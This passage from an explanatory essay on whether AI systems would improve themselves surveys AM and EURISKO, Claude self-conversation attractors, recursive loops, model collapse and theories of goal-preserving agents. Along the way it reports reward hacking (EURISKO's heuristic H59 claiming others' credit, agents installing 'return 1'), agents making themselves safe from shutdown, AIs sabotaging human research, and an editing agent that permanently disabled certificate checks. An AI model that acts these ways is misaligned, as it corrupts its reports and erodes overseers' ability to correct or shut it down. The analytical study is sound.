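The same journal printed a reply directly after this criticism. In *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*, Lenat and Brown conceded that learning new heuristics had been much harder than Lenat expected. They attributed AM's success largely to how it represented concepts, and asked "where the meaning really resides" in what such programs discover. That is a fair question about AM's numbers, because they were lists containing only copies of the symbol T, and it was a person who called them numbers.

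Dietterich (1987), in *Lenat's AM program*, objected that nobody had properly tested any of the explanations. Lenat had by then added a third, that such programs needed a huge stock of common knowledge about the world. Dietterich suspected that neither the heuristics nor LISP mattered much, and that AM's basic operations for making concepts produced a lot of interesting mathematics. As evidence, he cited Wei-Min Shen, a student who had applied a set of operations by brute force and rediscovered addition, multiplication, square roots, logarithms and more, without editing any concept's code. Shen's result is a serious problem for the LISP explanation, but it is weaker evidence about discovery in general, because Shen could choose his operations knowing what AM had found.

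Haase, who had partly rebuilt both programs, argued in *Discovery Systems* (1987) that discovery continues only if a program can use its new concepts to make further ones. Otherwise it stops at the level it has reached. When a program does reuse its concepts, the number of possibilities explodes. A hundred concepts give 10,000 ordered pairs, and if every pair makes a new concept, those 10,000 concepts give 100 million pairs.

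AM's most important step came from a heuristic called CANONIZE, which used the idea of "same size" to turn every list into a row of identical symbols. These rows gave AM its numbers. But CANONIZE worked by detecting simple changes to the structure of lists, and the rows had no structure left, so it was never used again.

Haase's explanation fits the decline better than Dietterich's. A rich starting area can explain why AM found so much at first. But for the discoveries to continue, each new area also has to be rich and the program needs operations that work there, and adding more ideas does not provide either.

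### Rewarding difference instead of progress

AM's measure of interest combined many human judgments about mathematics. Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley tried a much simpler approach called novelty search, which rewards a candidate only for being different from earlier ones. In experiments reported in 2011, they evolved small neural networks to steer a simulated robot through a maze. Each network's score was the average distance between the robot's final position and the nearest final positions of other robots, both current ones and a stored sample of past ones. The exit's location was not part of the score.

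The comparison was an ordinary search that rewarded robots for finishing close to the exit. In a maze of medium difficulty, both methods always succeeded, but novelty search needed about a third as many trials. In a harder maze, with dead ends close to the exit, the ordinary search succeeded in 3 of 40 runs and novelty search in 39. A robot in a dead end has to move away from the exit to reach it. The ordinary search gives it a lower score for moving away, while novelty search soon stops rewarding robots for crashing in the same place.

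However, novelty search's success depended partly on the maze's walls. When Lehman and Stanley removed part of the outer wall, robots could score well by wandering off into empty space, and novelty search succeeded in only 5 of 100 runs, compared with 2 for the ordinary search. The easy ways of being different never run out in open space, whereas a search in a closed maze eventually uses them up and has to find harder ones.

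The researchers had also decided to count only differences in the robot's final position. Dividing each of its two coordinates into ten ranges gives 100 regions to visit. With ten measurements instead of two, there would be 10 billion regions, and a search could keep finding new ones for as long as anyone paid to run it, without doing anything useful.

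## Do language models left without a task accelerate, wander or settle?

AM and EURISKO rated their own ideas, and novelty search rated how different each candidate was. When a language model talks to a copy of itself, it has no rating to follow, and each reply responds to the one before. This is about as close to free association as anyone has tested on modern AI. In the simplest version, the model's weights stay fixed and only the text is fed back into it.

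### Two copies of Claude

Before releasing Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, Anthropic connected two copies of the model and gave them prompts such as "You have complete freedom". In at least 90% of the 200 conversations it analyzed, each 30 turns long, the copies soon began discussing consciousness or their own existence. They then thanked each other profusely, and by turn 30 most had moved on to cosmic unity, often with Sanskrit, emoji or blank messages. One transcript contained 2,725 spiral emoji. Anthropic called this a "spiritual bliss" attractor and reported that it had not intentionally trained the model to behave this way.

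Kyle Fish, who set up the experiments at Anthropic, recalls in Asterisk's *Claude Finds God* that practically every conversation followed the same arc, with some variation in flavor and endpoint.

The outcome depended on whether the copies could end the conversation. When they could, they did so after about seven turns, having covered consciousness and gratitude but not bliss. The lack of a task can't be the whole explanation, because the same state appeared within 50 turns in about 13% of automated safety tests, where the model did have a task or role.

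The blogger Scott Alexander has suggested that each copy reflects back a slightly stronger version of the other's tendencies. If every reply were 10% warmer than the last, the thirtieth would be about 16 times as warm as the first. This growth would be runaway at first, but a message can only be so warm, and once the replies reach that limit, the conversation can only repeat itself.

Activity in these conversations can't grow without limit, because each message prompts exactly one reply, which fixes the branching number at 1. The conversations do show whether ideas keep developing without direction.

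Anthropic repeated the experiment on a range of Claude models for a report in April 2026, again with 200 conversations of 30 turns for each model. The topics and endings had changed a lot:

| Model | Most common topic | A common ending |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Consciousness | Spiritual bliss (32% of conversations) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | The performative side of the exchange (46%) | Trading single emoji (57%) |
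| Claude Mythos Preview | Uncertainty about its own experience (50%) | Circular talk about being unable to stop (55%) |

The bliss state disappeared from the 4.5 generation onward, so it came from how Anthropic had trained particular models rather than from free association in general. The tendency to end in repetition lasted longer. In some conversations, the copies began by inventing a small task but dropped it within a few turns. In one, two copies of Mythos Preview wrote a sonnet together and then kept saying goodbye. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the June models Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 has no section on self-conversation, so the pattern may have changed again.

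Anthropic also tested what Mythos Preview does when a user repeatedly sends only "hi". For about seven turns it remarked on the repetition. It then started something playful, often a serial story, and made it more and more elaborate over 50 to 100 turns. One story had 11 animals on a quest against a villain named Lord Bye-ron. Eventually the replies shrank to an emoji or two. This is evidence about the size of the output, which here grew for a long time with almost no new input before it collapsed.

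### Does each model have its own attractor?

Anthropic studied only its own models. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) compared seven models from several companies. They had two copies of a model debate each of 20 controversial topics for 20 turns, with one copy in favor and the other against. They converted every reply into an embedding, a list of 384 numbers that puts texts with similar meanings close together, and subtracted the average embedding for that topic. The result should depend more on how a model argues than on the topic.

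The debates began close together and then separated by model. Each model's final replies tended to fall in the same broad region whatever the topic. Repeated runs of selected debates ended in similar regions, and the models still separated when both copies had neutral roles.

However, Ko and Geiping's main measure of separation is weaker evidence than it appears. It divides the average squared distance between a model's final replies and those of the nearest other model by the spread of the model's own replies, which is their average squared distance from their center. They treat any score above 1 as separation, and the scores ranged from 1.50 to 4.08. But the average squared distance between two sets of points equals the sum of their spreads plus the squared distance between their centers. Two sets with the same spread and the same center would therefore score 2 and so count as separate.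 All but one of the models scored below 2.4, so the repeated runs are better evidence than the scores.

The debates between different models are also informative. Ko and Geiping measured how far each model moved toward its partner:

α = (m − a)·(b − a) / |b − a|²

Here a and b are where the model and its partner finish when each debates itself, and m is where the model finishes when the two debate each other. An α of 0 means the model has not moved toward its partner, and an α of 1 means it has moved the whole way. Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged 0.27 and GPT-4.1 nano 0.67, so some models move much further toward their partners than others. Claude Haiku often commented on the conversation itself, and its partners began to do the same. Habits, including cheating, can also spread through larger groups of agents.

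On average, two different models finished 23.6% closer together when debating each other than when each debated itself. They also moved off the line between their usual end points, by around 80% of the distance between those points. Some of that movement may be ordinary variation between runs, but a mixed conversation doesn't seem to end in a simple average of the two models.

Opinions did not become steadily more extreme either. When both copies had neutral roles, each model's stated position leveled off at its own typical strength. The test lasted only twenty turns, though, and many of the models were small and cheap.

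### Contracting, oscillating and exploring

In a conversation the text keeps growing and two speakers take turns, which makes it hard to see what causes what. Tacheny (2025), in *Geometric Dynamics of Agentic Loops in Large Language Models*, reduced the loop to one instruction applied repeatedly, with each output replacing the last:

aₜ₊₁ = F(aₜ)

where aₜ is the text at step t and F is the model together with its instruction. The loop contracts if it eventually stays in one small region of meaning. It oscillates if it keeps returning to several regions in turn, and it explores if it settles in none of them.

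Tacheny ran two loops for 50 steps on a model with 8 billion weights, both starting from a sentence about music connecting people across cultures. In one loop, the model was told to make the sentence slightly more natural while keeping its meaning, and the loop contracted. Each version scored between 0.82 and 0.95 for similarity to the previous one, on a scale with a maximum of 1, and similarity to the original leveled off near 0.75.

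The other instruction was to summarize the text and then negate its main idea in an abstract way. Similarity between consecutive versions was mostly between 0.2 and 0.6, similarity to the original was mostly below 0.2, and no stable region appeared. Tacheny concludes that the prompt determines which kind of loop you get. This is plausible, but it rests on one reported run of each loop.

The exploring loop wandered but did not accelerate. Its jumps were large and erratic, with no sign that they kept getting larger. Tacheny's description of the loop as diverging without bound is misleading, because the embeddings all lie on a sphere of fixed size, which limits how far apart two texts can be.

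Neither loop oscillated. But according to Ko and Geiping, Wang and colleagues found in 2025 that repeated paraphrasing can settle into a cycle between two versions of a text. The two findings may be compatible, because two paraphrases of a sentence mean almost the same thing and Tacheny's method could count such a cycle as a single region.

### What it takes to escape

New input might still move a settled loop out of its attractor. Kaplanski (2026), in *Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops*, tested this by inserting text into 30-step loops run mainly on GPT-4o mini. The result depended heavily on the update rule, which determines what the model sees at the next step. An "append" loop adds each output to a growing transcript, while a "replace" loop keeps only the latest output.

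In the append loop, half of the runs finished in a different group of end states from a matching undisturbed run once the inserted text, written to fit the conversation, reached about 40 tokens (roughly 30 words). Even without inserted text, two runs finished in different groups about 35% of the time, because the model chooses its words partly at random. After subtracting that baseline, the largest effect was about 32 percentage points.

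More runs left their original group and were still outside it at the end when the loop kept its full history. When it kept only the latest 12,000 characters, the inserted text dropped out after 10 to 15 steps, and even 400 tokens of inserted text had this effect in only about 36% of runs. With the full history, 400 tokens were enough in about half of the runs, and 1,500 tokens in 75–80%. Varied text also worked better than the same passage repeated.

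The replace loop seemed far easier to redirect, but mostly for the trivial reason that the inserted text replaced the entire old state. When Kaplanski let the model read the inserted text once without saving it as the new state, only 12–32% of runs switched.

So part of what looks like a model's attractor comes from the scaffold around it. A system that could edit its own scaffold could change what it keeps in memory, which would change how easily a new idea takes hold and might also make a bad idea harder to remove.

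### Agents with a memory and no task

Those loops could only produce text. In *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, Szeider (2025) gave agents an editable memory and a way to message a human operator, and told them they had no task and could do what they wanted. Each agent ran for ten cycles and ended every cycle with a private note to itself, which it read at the start of the next. The study ran each of six models three times, for 18 runs in total.

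The agents behaved in three ways. In seven runs, the agent set itself a project and worked on it. In four, it ran experiments on its own behavior, and in the other seven it developed theories about its own nature. The behavior depended strongly on the model. Agents running OpenAI's GPT-5 and o3 took on projects in all six of their runs, and those running Claude Opus 4.1 developed theories about their own nature in all three of theirs. Agents running xAI's Grok 4 did something different each time.

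One o3 agent started with ant colonies and invented a search algorithm in which "negative pheromones" mark bad routes. It worked out some of the mathematics, wrote a test program, and found four bugs by reasoning through the code. It could not run the program, so it could not find out whether the algorithm worked.

An agent using Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro wrongly predicted its first action in the next cycle. It then decided to predict only the general type of action, which is easier to get right. This may have been a sensible change to the experiment, but it also shows how easily a system can lower a standard it sets for itself.

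These agents stuck with their projects much longer than the copies of Claude in Anthropic's conversations. Their memory and notes probably helped. The prompt may have too, because it described the agent as designed for "continuous exploration" and instructed it to choose what to explore, which is a kind of task.

Saving a note is a small self-modification, and the agents finished with about 6 to 32 memory entries, depending on the model. Their memories grew, but ten cycles are too few to show whether the growth would speed up. Szeider also reports that no agent asked for more capabilities. This is only mildly reassuring, since the agents had no tools for changing their code and little time to encounter their limits.

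Settling in conversation is only indirect evidence about systems that can rewrite themselves. In all of these experiments the weights and the main scaffold stayed the same, so whatever drew the text toward an attractor was still there at every step. A system that edits its own code might remove or strengthen that influence. It could also break itself, as EURISKO did.

### Training on your own output

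A model's weights do change if it trains on text that it or an earlier version wrote. In 2024, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues reported in *Nature* that repeating this training makes rare cases disappear and the output less and less varied, an effect called model collapse.

Sampling alone can cause some of the loss. Suppose every model reproduces the frequencies in its training data perfectly, and a phrase appears in one passage out of 50,000. If the model writes 50,000 new passages, the phrase will appear in one of them on average, but there is about a 37% chance that it will appear in none, leaving the next model no example to learn from. In Turing's terms, the phrase has a branching number of exactly 1, and it has about an 84% chance of disappearing within ten generations. A phrase that starts in 20 passages has only about a 3% chance of disappearing in that time. In practice, rare phrases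 are more likely to disappear than these figures suggest, because the usual settings for generating text favor likely words.

In *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) followed two models, each with 7 billion weights, through ten generations. In each generation, the current model wrote 50,000 passages, which the researchers used to train the next one. Each round of training started from the same original weights, so only the text carried over.

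With no filter on the text, the rarest quarter of sentence constructions kept 32% of its original variety by the tenth generation, compared with 88% for the most common quarter. Constructions that depend on context, such as rhetorical questions, disappeared first. Verbs also became more regular. "Wrung" had become "wringed" by the third generation, while the much more common "went" mostly survived all ten.

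On a test of handling familiar words in new combinations, accuracy rose from 34% to 39% after three generations, then fell to 21% after ten, so anyone who stopped at the third generation would have concluded that the model was improving itself.

A related score, for how consistently sentences with similar meanings have similar structures, followed the same path. It started at 0.41, peaked at 0.47 and ended at 0.31. When the researchers began with artificially regular text instead, it started at 0.52 and ended at 0.33. The gap between the two chains shrank from 0.11 to 0.02, which suggests that both were heading toward the same attractor. Guo and colleagues connect this with a 2007 proof by Thomas Griffiths and Michael Kalish that a chain of idealized learners, each learning from the one before, converges on the assumptions the learners share, whatever data the first one saw. The language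 models had probably not converged yet, because the unfiltered score was still dropping between generations seven and ten.

The researchers then tried two filters that each kept 70% of the passages. One chose passages at random, which made no significant difference to the final score (0.33). The other used a larger model to rate each passage on whether a reader could answer questions from it, whether it was consistent, and whether it kept its meaning when summarized. With this second filter, the score had risen to 0.48 by the end, and accuracy on the test of new combinations had risen to 41%.

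The larger model acted as a filter that the models in training could not change, and it prevented most of the damage. Irregular verb forms still declined by about 15%, compared with 43% without a filter. The filtered score peaked at 0.51 in the fifth generation and then slipped, so the filter did not produce the limitless growth described in one formal model, where a system turns noise into meaning and grows as it takes in its own output.

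### Gwern's daydreaming loop

Filtering can also be part of a system for finding new ideas. In the 2025 essay *LLM Daydreaming*, the independent writer Gwern Branwen pointed out that people often have ideas while thinking about nothing in particular, whereas a language model does nothing between prompts. Gwern proposed a background process that picks two concepts at random from memory and asks a model for a non-obvious connection between them. A second model, the critic, judges whether the result is worth keeping. Ideas that pass go into memory, where the process can later pair them with other concepts.

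A system that freely combines ideas and keeps only those a critic accepts can produce more ideas from each new one as its memory grows. A new idea in a memory of N concepts creates N new pairs. If a fraction p of pairs produces something the critic accepts, each accepted idea eventually leads to pN more, a figure called the branching number. With p at 1 in 500, the branching number exceeds one once memory holds more than 500 concepts, which makes the process supercritical, and it keeps rising as memory fills up. But without more computing power, the extra pairs would only lengthen the queue of pairs waiting to be tried.

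Random pairing has no standard for what to keep, so the critic supplies one. Because good ideas are so rare, the critic has to reject almost all the bad ones. If one pairing in 1,000 produces a good idea, and the critic accepts 90% of good ideas and 5% of bad ones, then out of 100,000 pairings it adds 90 good ideas and 4,995 bad ones to memory. Less than 2% of the additions are good, and later pairings draw on them. To raise that share to about half, the critic would have to accept only one bad idea in 1,000.

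More pairings won't fix this, since they add good and bad ideas in the same proportion. The critic has to get better or get help from outside the loop, such as an experiment or a program it can run. A second language model used as the critic may share the first one's blind spots. Guo and colleagues worried about this with their own filter, and confirmed that an evaluator from a different model family had a similar effect.

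## Would an agent without a fixed goal keep changing itself?

Unlike Gwern's random pairing, an agent with a goal can judge for itself which candidates to keep, by whether they help it reach that goal. According to a well-known argument, any sufficiently capable agent with a goal will improve itself, even if nobody tells it to. Most of the evidence is theory about idealized agents, and it covers whether an agent has reasons to increase its own capability, but not how fast it could do so.

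### Omohundro's drives

In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2008) argued that goal-seeking systems of any design will tend to improve themselves and protect their goals unless designers explicitly counteract these tendencies, which he called drives.

Changing its own software is unusually valuable for such a system because it affects everything the system does afterwards. Suppose a chess program that aims to win as many games as possible wins 10 a day. If it stops playing for 10 days to write a version that wins 11 a day, it gives up 100 wins and then takes another 100 days to make up the loss. The program should do this if it expects to run for a year, but not if it expects to run for a month. The drive to self-modify therefore depends on how far ahead the system looks as well as on whether it has a goal.

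By the same reasoning, an agent should avoid changing its goal. In a talk published as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), Omohundro imagined a book-loving agent that acquires the goal of burning books, through a mutation or a malicious suggestion. This change is terrible by the standard of the agent's present goal. He expected self-improving systems to express their goals as a utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome so that an agent can rank its options. He expected them to then guard that function carefully.

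One reason he gave is that inconsistent preferences waste resources. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis can drive around forever without ending up anywhere better. Similarly, an agent with circular preferences about its own code would replace version A with B, B with C and C with A, and each change would look like an improvement. It would modify itself endlessly, but the changes would never speed up or make it more capable.

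### An agent with nothing to prefer

Omohundro's argument doesn't apply to an agent without a goal. If an agent's utility function assigns every outcome a utility of 5, every candidate modification has an expected utility of 5, whether it doubles the agent's speed or deletes half its code. Similarly, the legal scholar Peter Salib writes in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024) that an agent with no awareness of goals "knows of no dimension along which to improve itself".

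An indifferent agent may still change, but something other than a preference has to cause the changes. Chance caused many of them in Tierra, and habits from training seem to have steered the conversations between copies of Claude. The cause can also be a built-in routine. A language model running in a loop will rewrite its scaffold if prompted to, whether or not the rewrite serves any goal the model has. ELITE improved in much this way, so a system can get better without preferring to. But Omohundro's argument gives no reason to expect an indifferent agent to improve, or to keep its improvements, since it has no reason to protect them.

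### Three ways to value a rewrite

An agent may have a goal but also be able to rewrite it. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, give the example of an agent that earns rewards for playing chess. It discovers a bug in its text interface that lets it replace its utility function with "return 1", which gives every outcome the maximum score. Whether it does so depends on how it values the future:

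- A hedonistic agent scores each future outcome with the utility function it will have by then.
- An ignorant agent scores the future with its present function, but overlooks how the rewrite will affect its later choices.
- A realistic agent also uses its present function, and foresees what the rewritten agent will do.

Suppose the chess agent has only two actions, and its original utility function gives 0.8 per turn for playing well and 0.2 for playing carelessly. The agent values each turn 10% less than the one before, so a constant score of *s* per turn is worth *s* × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …), or 10*s*, in total. If the agent keeps its utility function, it plays well forever and expects a total of 8.

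Suppose the agent makes one good move and installs "return 1" at the same time. Its later self has no reason to prefer either action. If it chooses by flipping a coin, it averages 0.5 per turn under the original function, and the total is 0.8 + 0.9 × 5 = 5.3.

| Agent | Expected total if it keeps its function | Expected total if it installs "return 1" | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 8 | 10 | Installs it |
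| Ignorant | 8 | 8 | Either |
| Realistic | 8 | 5.3 | Refuses |

The ignorant agent expects 8 whether or not it installs the rewrite, because it assumes it will go on playing well. It may install the rewrite by accident and then get only 5.3 by its original standard.

Once "return 1" is in place, the search can't find an improvement, because the agent already expects 10, the highest possible total, and every further candidate also scores 10. If the agent adopts only candidates that score higher than its current version, it will never change again. If it also accepts ties, it will accept every candidate, and its code will change without direction. Neither rule favors more capable versions.

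There may be one exception. Everitt and colleagues warn that in the worst case, such an agent would care only about surviving to keep receiving its score, although they also describe milder cases in which it doesn't care about being shut down. They leave open which would happen, but it seems to depend on whether a shutdown counts as one more outcome worth 1 or as the end of all scoring. If it ends the scoring, a 1% risk of shutdown each turn lowers the expected total from 10 to about 9.2, so the agent can gain about 0.8 by making itself safe. Securing that small gain might take a lot of capability.

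A badly chosen goal can lead to a similar result without any rewrite. Omohundro describes a chess robot with an internal register that counts its wins. If its goal is to maximize the number in the register, it can just increase the number and stop playing. EURISKO's heuristic H59 similarly raised its own score by taking credit for other heuristics' discoveries. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Strong Orthogonality Thesis*, argue that an agent like this still has its original goal, which people had misidentified.

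Everitt and colleagues prove that a realistic agent is safe from the first problem. If it starts by choosing perfectly, every later version of itself also chooses perfectly, as judged by the original utility function. It can still adopt useful changes, such as code that behaves the same but runs faster. The Gödel machine, a theoretical design, would adopt only rewrites that it had proved beneficial. But the theorem covers only changes to the agent, so a realistic agent might still tamper with the chess program that sends its rewards.

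A fixed goal can also stop useful change. Agents often need to try actions that look worse than the best known option, in case they turn out to be better. Because such exploration usually lowers expected utility, a realistic agent may rewrite itself to stop exploring. If its designers intended it to learn its goal gradually, it may also rewrite itself to stop learning and keep its initial goal.

### When the choices are only nearly perfect

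Everitt and colleagues' proof requires an agent that always makes the best choice. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, studied agents that fall slightly short. At the start, such an agent expects a total at most ε below the best it could get, with each step's utility counting for γ times as much as the step before. By step *t*, its expected future total can have fallen by as much as

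min(ε/γ^(t−1), 1/(1−γ))

where the second term is everything there is to lose. The proof is short. A loss of δ at step *t* counts for only γ^(t−1) × δ at the start. The agent stays within its permitted error as long as this is no more than ε, so δ can be as large as ε/γ^(t−1).

With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01, the initial error is a thousandth of the maximum total of 10. The possible loss is 0.08 at step 21 and 1.9 at step 51. From step 67 onward, the agent could lose everything. More patient agents deteriorate more slowly. With γ = 0.99 and the same proportional error, the agent could not lose everything until step 689.

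A single bad rewrite is enough to produce this result, without many small mistakes building on one another. An agent could play perfectly for 66 steps and then turn itself into one that never scores again. Discounted to the start, the loss is 10 × 0.9⁶⁶, which is just under 0.01 and so within the permitted error. The loss grows exponentially because the agent discounts the future, so it can treat a distant disaster as negligible.

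By contrast, the loss does not grow if the agent chooses perfectly but has slightly wrong beliefs or a slightly wrong goal. If its utility function is off by at most 0.01 per step, it loses at most 0.2 out of 10, however long it runs. It protects its slightly wrong goal as carefully as it would protect the right one.

Tětek and colleagues assume that the agent can change itself in any way at any time, that nobody corrects it, and that its rewrites don't directly affect the world around it. The theorem describes the worst case, and they stress that actual agents may do better. Their comparison with agents that can't modify themselves also slightly favors those agents, because it assumes that their choices stay within ε of the best at every step. Still, the theorem shows that a nearly perfect agent may not stay nearly perfect once it can replace the procedure that makes its choices.

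Real systems can pass on a bad change. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Roesner and Kohno on Hyperagents, a system in which one agent edits both a second agent and its own editing procedure. Some of the tasks involved websites with self-signed security certificates, and the editing agent added a permanent instruction to skip certificate checks. Later versions inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code for ordinary tasks, even after further rounds on clean tasks. The flaw's persistence is not evidence of the exponential decline in the theorem.

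### Would its successor share its goals?

Salib accepts that agents have reasons to protect their goals, and he argues that this gives an AI reason not to improve itself. People worry that a more capable AI might have goals that conflict with theirs, and he argues that an AI deciding whether to build a better one has the same reason to worry. The danger remains if the AI retrains itself instead of building a separate successor, because training can change its goals.

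Copying the goal does not necessarily help. If an AI and its successor each get credit only for the paper clips they make themselves, they will compete for metal. They could share a single score instead, but the successor might still come to value something different. In Salib's example, the original earns its score by bending metal and comes to value bending for its own sake. The successor discovers that casting paper clips is more efficient and comes to value casting, so it fails by the original's standard even though it makes more paper clips.

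Some experimental evidence supports this part of the argument. Salib cites an AI that researchers trained to open chests using keys, in an environment that always had more chests than keys. When they later gave it twice as many keys as chests, it still collected all the keys before opening the last chest. It had apparently learned to value keys, although only opening chests had earned a reward. A scoring rule is easy to copy, but learned goals like this one are spread across a model's weights and are much harder to find.

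Salib thinks an AI will probably learn to recognize this danger before it can improve itself, and to improve itself before it can reliably pass on its goals. He therefore predicts that progress will plateau for a time at roughly human level, "at least if AIs have their way".

Many improvements pose little risk to an agent's goals, which is a serious problem for this argument. An AI could use faster processors, add a search tool, or replace code with a faster version that provably gives the same output. It could also keep a backup. A contributor to the online discussion *Does the hardness of AI alignment undermine FOOM* ("foom" is slang for a very rapid intelligence explosion) adds that an AI could test changes on copies of itself and inspect its own workings far more closely than people can inspect theirs.

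Salib concedes that faster hardware is relatively low-risk, but argues that building it might require a semiconductor factory, which people would probably notice, and that a mind running much faster might develop different priorities. He adds that copies can become competitors if each values only its own work. An AI could avoid some of this competition by deleting each copy once it finishes its task. Salib's argument is fairly convincing about retraining but much less convincing about tools and processors, which could improve an agent a great deal.

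An AI may have reason to build a successor even if the successor might not share its goal. Suppose the AI expects to make 10 million paper clips by itself, while a successor would make 100 million if it shared the goal and none otherwise. Building the successor yields more paper clips on average if there is more than a 10% chance that it shares the goal. The threshold would be lower if people were likely to shut down the original soon.

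Competition makes restraint harder. An AI that refuses to improve itself may lose to one that does, or its developers may replace it. Salib replies that AIs might cooperate better than people do, because they could show one another their code and there may be only a few of them at first. They might also sabotage human research to stop people from building something more capable.

But this kind of agreement has to include almost every capable AI. If 99 out of 100 refuse to build a successor, the next generation will come from the one that doesn't, which may be the AI that cares least about preserving its goals. *AIs should also refuse to work on capabilities research*, a later essay, argues for restraint but mentions possible exceptions, including AIs that value acceleration for its own sake. Such an AI might consider even a successor with different goals a success.

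So far, people have made most of these decisions. By October 2026, Pu and colleagues had described several systems that revise their own improvement procedures. Developers designed them to do this, so Salib's argument about what an AI would choose for itself has had little chance to apply.

### When changing a goal pays

Omohundro allowed for a few cases in which an agent would want to change its utility function. The function might refer to itself or take up too much storage, or changing it might influence other agents. Miller and colleagues develop the third case in detail.

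They argue that adopting a different goal may serve an agent's current goal better than pretending to have it, because other agents may be able to tell the difference. An agent usually has reason to change its goal only if it expects to do better by its old utility function, cares how others treat it, and has a utility function that others can at least partly observe.

Suppose two agents have to agree on how to split $100, and get nothing if they fail. If one of them visibly changes its utility function so that it would hate to receive less than $80, the other will probably accept $20. If both make the change, they both get nothing. An agent can also make a promise believable by visibly giving itself a strong aversion to breaking its word.

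In a stranger example, an AI that wants as many paper clips as possible expects to meet enemies, so it visibly changes its utility function to hate green paper clips. Its enemies then make green paper clips to hurt it, which serves its original goal.

These examples are consistent with Everitt and colleagues' theorem, which assumes that an agent's changes to itself affect the world only through its actions. That assumption fails when other agents can inspect the agent's code.

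A series of such changes can go badly wrong even if each one serves the goal the agent has at the time. Miller and colleagues imagine an AI that values paper clips forming an alliance with one that values thumbtacks. To build trust, both change their goals to value the two equally. They then meet a powerful third AI that loves thumbtacks, hates paper clips, and threatens war unless they adopt its goal. Under their new goal, the extra thumbtacks from cooperating outweigh the loss of every paper clip, so they agree. The first AI, which was built to make paper clips, now wants to eliminate them.

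The agent could have prevented this by making its first change only on the condition that it would never accept a later change that was worse by its original goal. That condition would have given it a fixed standard again.

Miller and colleagues rely on game theory and invented cases, so nobody knows how often real agents would face such choices. They expect an agent's incentive to change its goal to depend on its surroundings. An AI far more powerful than everyone else has little incentive, because it doesn't need to worry about how others treat it. They think AIs in a world of closely matched rivals might give up most of their original goals and converge on nearly the same utility function, one that suits survival. Their goals would then have reached an attractor, much as the soups did when replicators took over, although the rivals could still compete to become more capable.

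## Can a system reliably tell which changes are improvements?

Even an agent with a fixed goal has to work out which changes to itself would serve that goal. Theorists can assume that an idealized agent does this perfectly, but a real gate has to evaluate each candidate change in a limited time. Several theorems cover what such a gate can guarantee. They mostly concern capability, since they address whether an accepted change makes the system better. The results about how flexible a system's models can become also concern size.

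### The Gödel machine

In *Gödel Machines*, Schmidhuber (2003) proposed a system that can rewrite any part of its own code, but only after proving mathematically that the rewrite will raise its expected utility.

The machine runs two programs side by side: an ordinary problem solver that interacts with the outside world, and a program that searches for proofs. The proofs start from axioms, which are statements assumed to be true. The axioms describe how each instruction changes the machine's memory, what code it started with, what its designers know about its surroundings, and how to calculate utility, taking computing time into account. The machine's code can describe the machine without circularity because a program can contain instructions for printing itself.

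The machine adopts a rewrite only if its searcher proves that switching now has a higher expected utility than leaving the current code running. The current code would keep searching, so this comparison includes every rewrite it might find later. Suppose adopting rewrite A is worth 50, counting everything the machine would do afterwards, while waiting would lead to rewrite B, worth 70 even after accounting for the delay. The machine can't prove that adopting A beats waiting, so it keeps searching.

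Schmidhuber proved that every rewrite the machine adopts is better than waiting for another, as long as the axioms are consistent. The machine's proof that a rewrite is worth making must account for everything the changed machine will do, including further rewrites, because all of this affects expected utility. The machine evaluates even a new utility function by its current one, as Everitt and colleagues' realistic agent does.

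The theorem doesn't guarantee that the machine will ever adopt a rewrite. It also depends on the axioms, and if they describe the world wrongly, a valid proof can support a harmful change. Rewrites also don't necessarily make the machine more capable. Schmidhuber points out that in a world where the best strategy is to press the same lever forever, the machine might delete most of its software, including the proof searcher, after which it would never improve again.

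### Why useful proofs may be out of reach

Some proofs should be easy. If a quick edit can double the speed of part of the machine's proof searcher, the machine only has to prove that the edit saves more time than it takes, without calculating the exact utility of making the edit or not.

Other useful rewrites have no proof. Gödel showed in 1931 that any consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. If the usefulness of a rewrite is one of those statements, the machine can't adopt the rewrite. People constantly adopt changes that they have tested but can't prove useful, so Schmidhuber overstates the limitation when he replies that people can't do much in such cases either.

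A Gödel machine's axioms can include probabilities, so it can reason about uncertainty, but it needs an exact mathematical model of whatever is uncertain. In *Statistical Gödel Machines*, Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025) see this requirement as the main practical difficulty for complex learning systems. For example, to prove that retraining a neural network will help, the machine would need axioms that describe the tasks the network will face and how retraining will change its answers.

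A proof can also exist but take too long to find. Schmidhuber's searcher tries out programs that write proofs, and it gives shorter programs more time. If the programming language has ten instructions, a program of 20 instructions gets about one step in every 10²⁰. At a billion steps a second, its first step comes after roughly 3,000 years. Schmidhuber proves that this search is as fast as possible up to a constant factor, but here that factor is large enough to make the search impractical. The machine could rewrite its searcher to be faster, but it would first have to use the slow one to find a proof that the rewrite is an improvement. It could also start with a much better searcher, because the guarantee that its changes are improvements doesn't depend on which searcher it uses.

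### The candidate that defeats every gate

Proof is only one way to judge a candidate. Moser and colleagues asked whether any automated gate that must always halt with a decision could get every decision right. Such a gate is sound if it never accepts a candidate that isn't an improvement, and complete if it never rejects one that is.

In their simplest case, a program scores 1 if it outputs 1 when given the input 0. It scores 0 if it outputs anything else or runs forever. Suppose someone has a gate that is both sound and complete. The following steps lead to a contradiction:

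1. Let the current system be a program that outputs 0, so its score is 0.
2. Write a candidate that contains the gate's code and can also obtain a copy of its own code. A standard theorem by the logician Stephen Kleene guarantees that such programs exist.
3. When the candidate runs, it uses the gate's code to work out whether the gate would accept it. If the answer is yes, it outputs 0. If the answer is no, it outputs 1.
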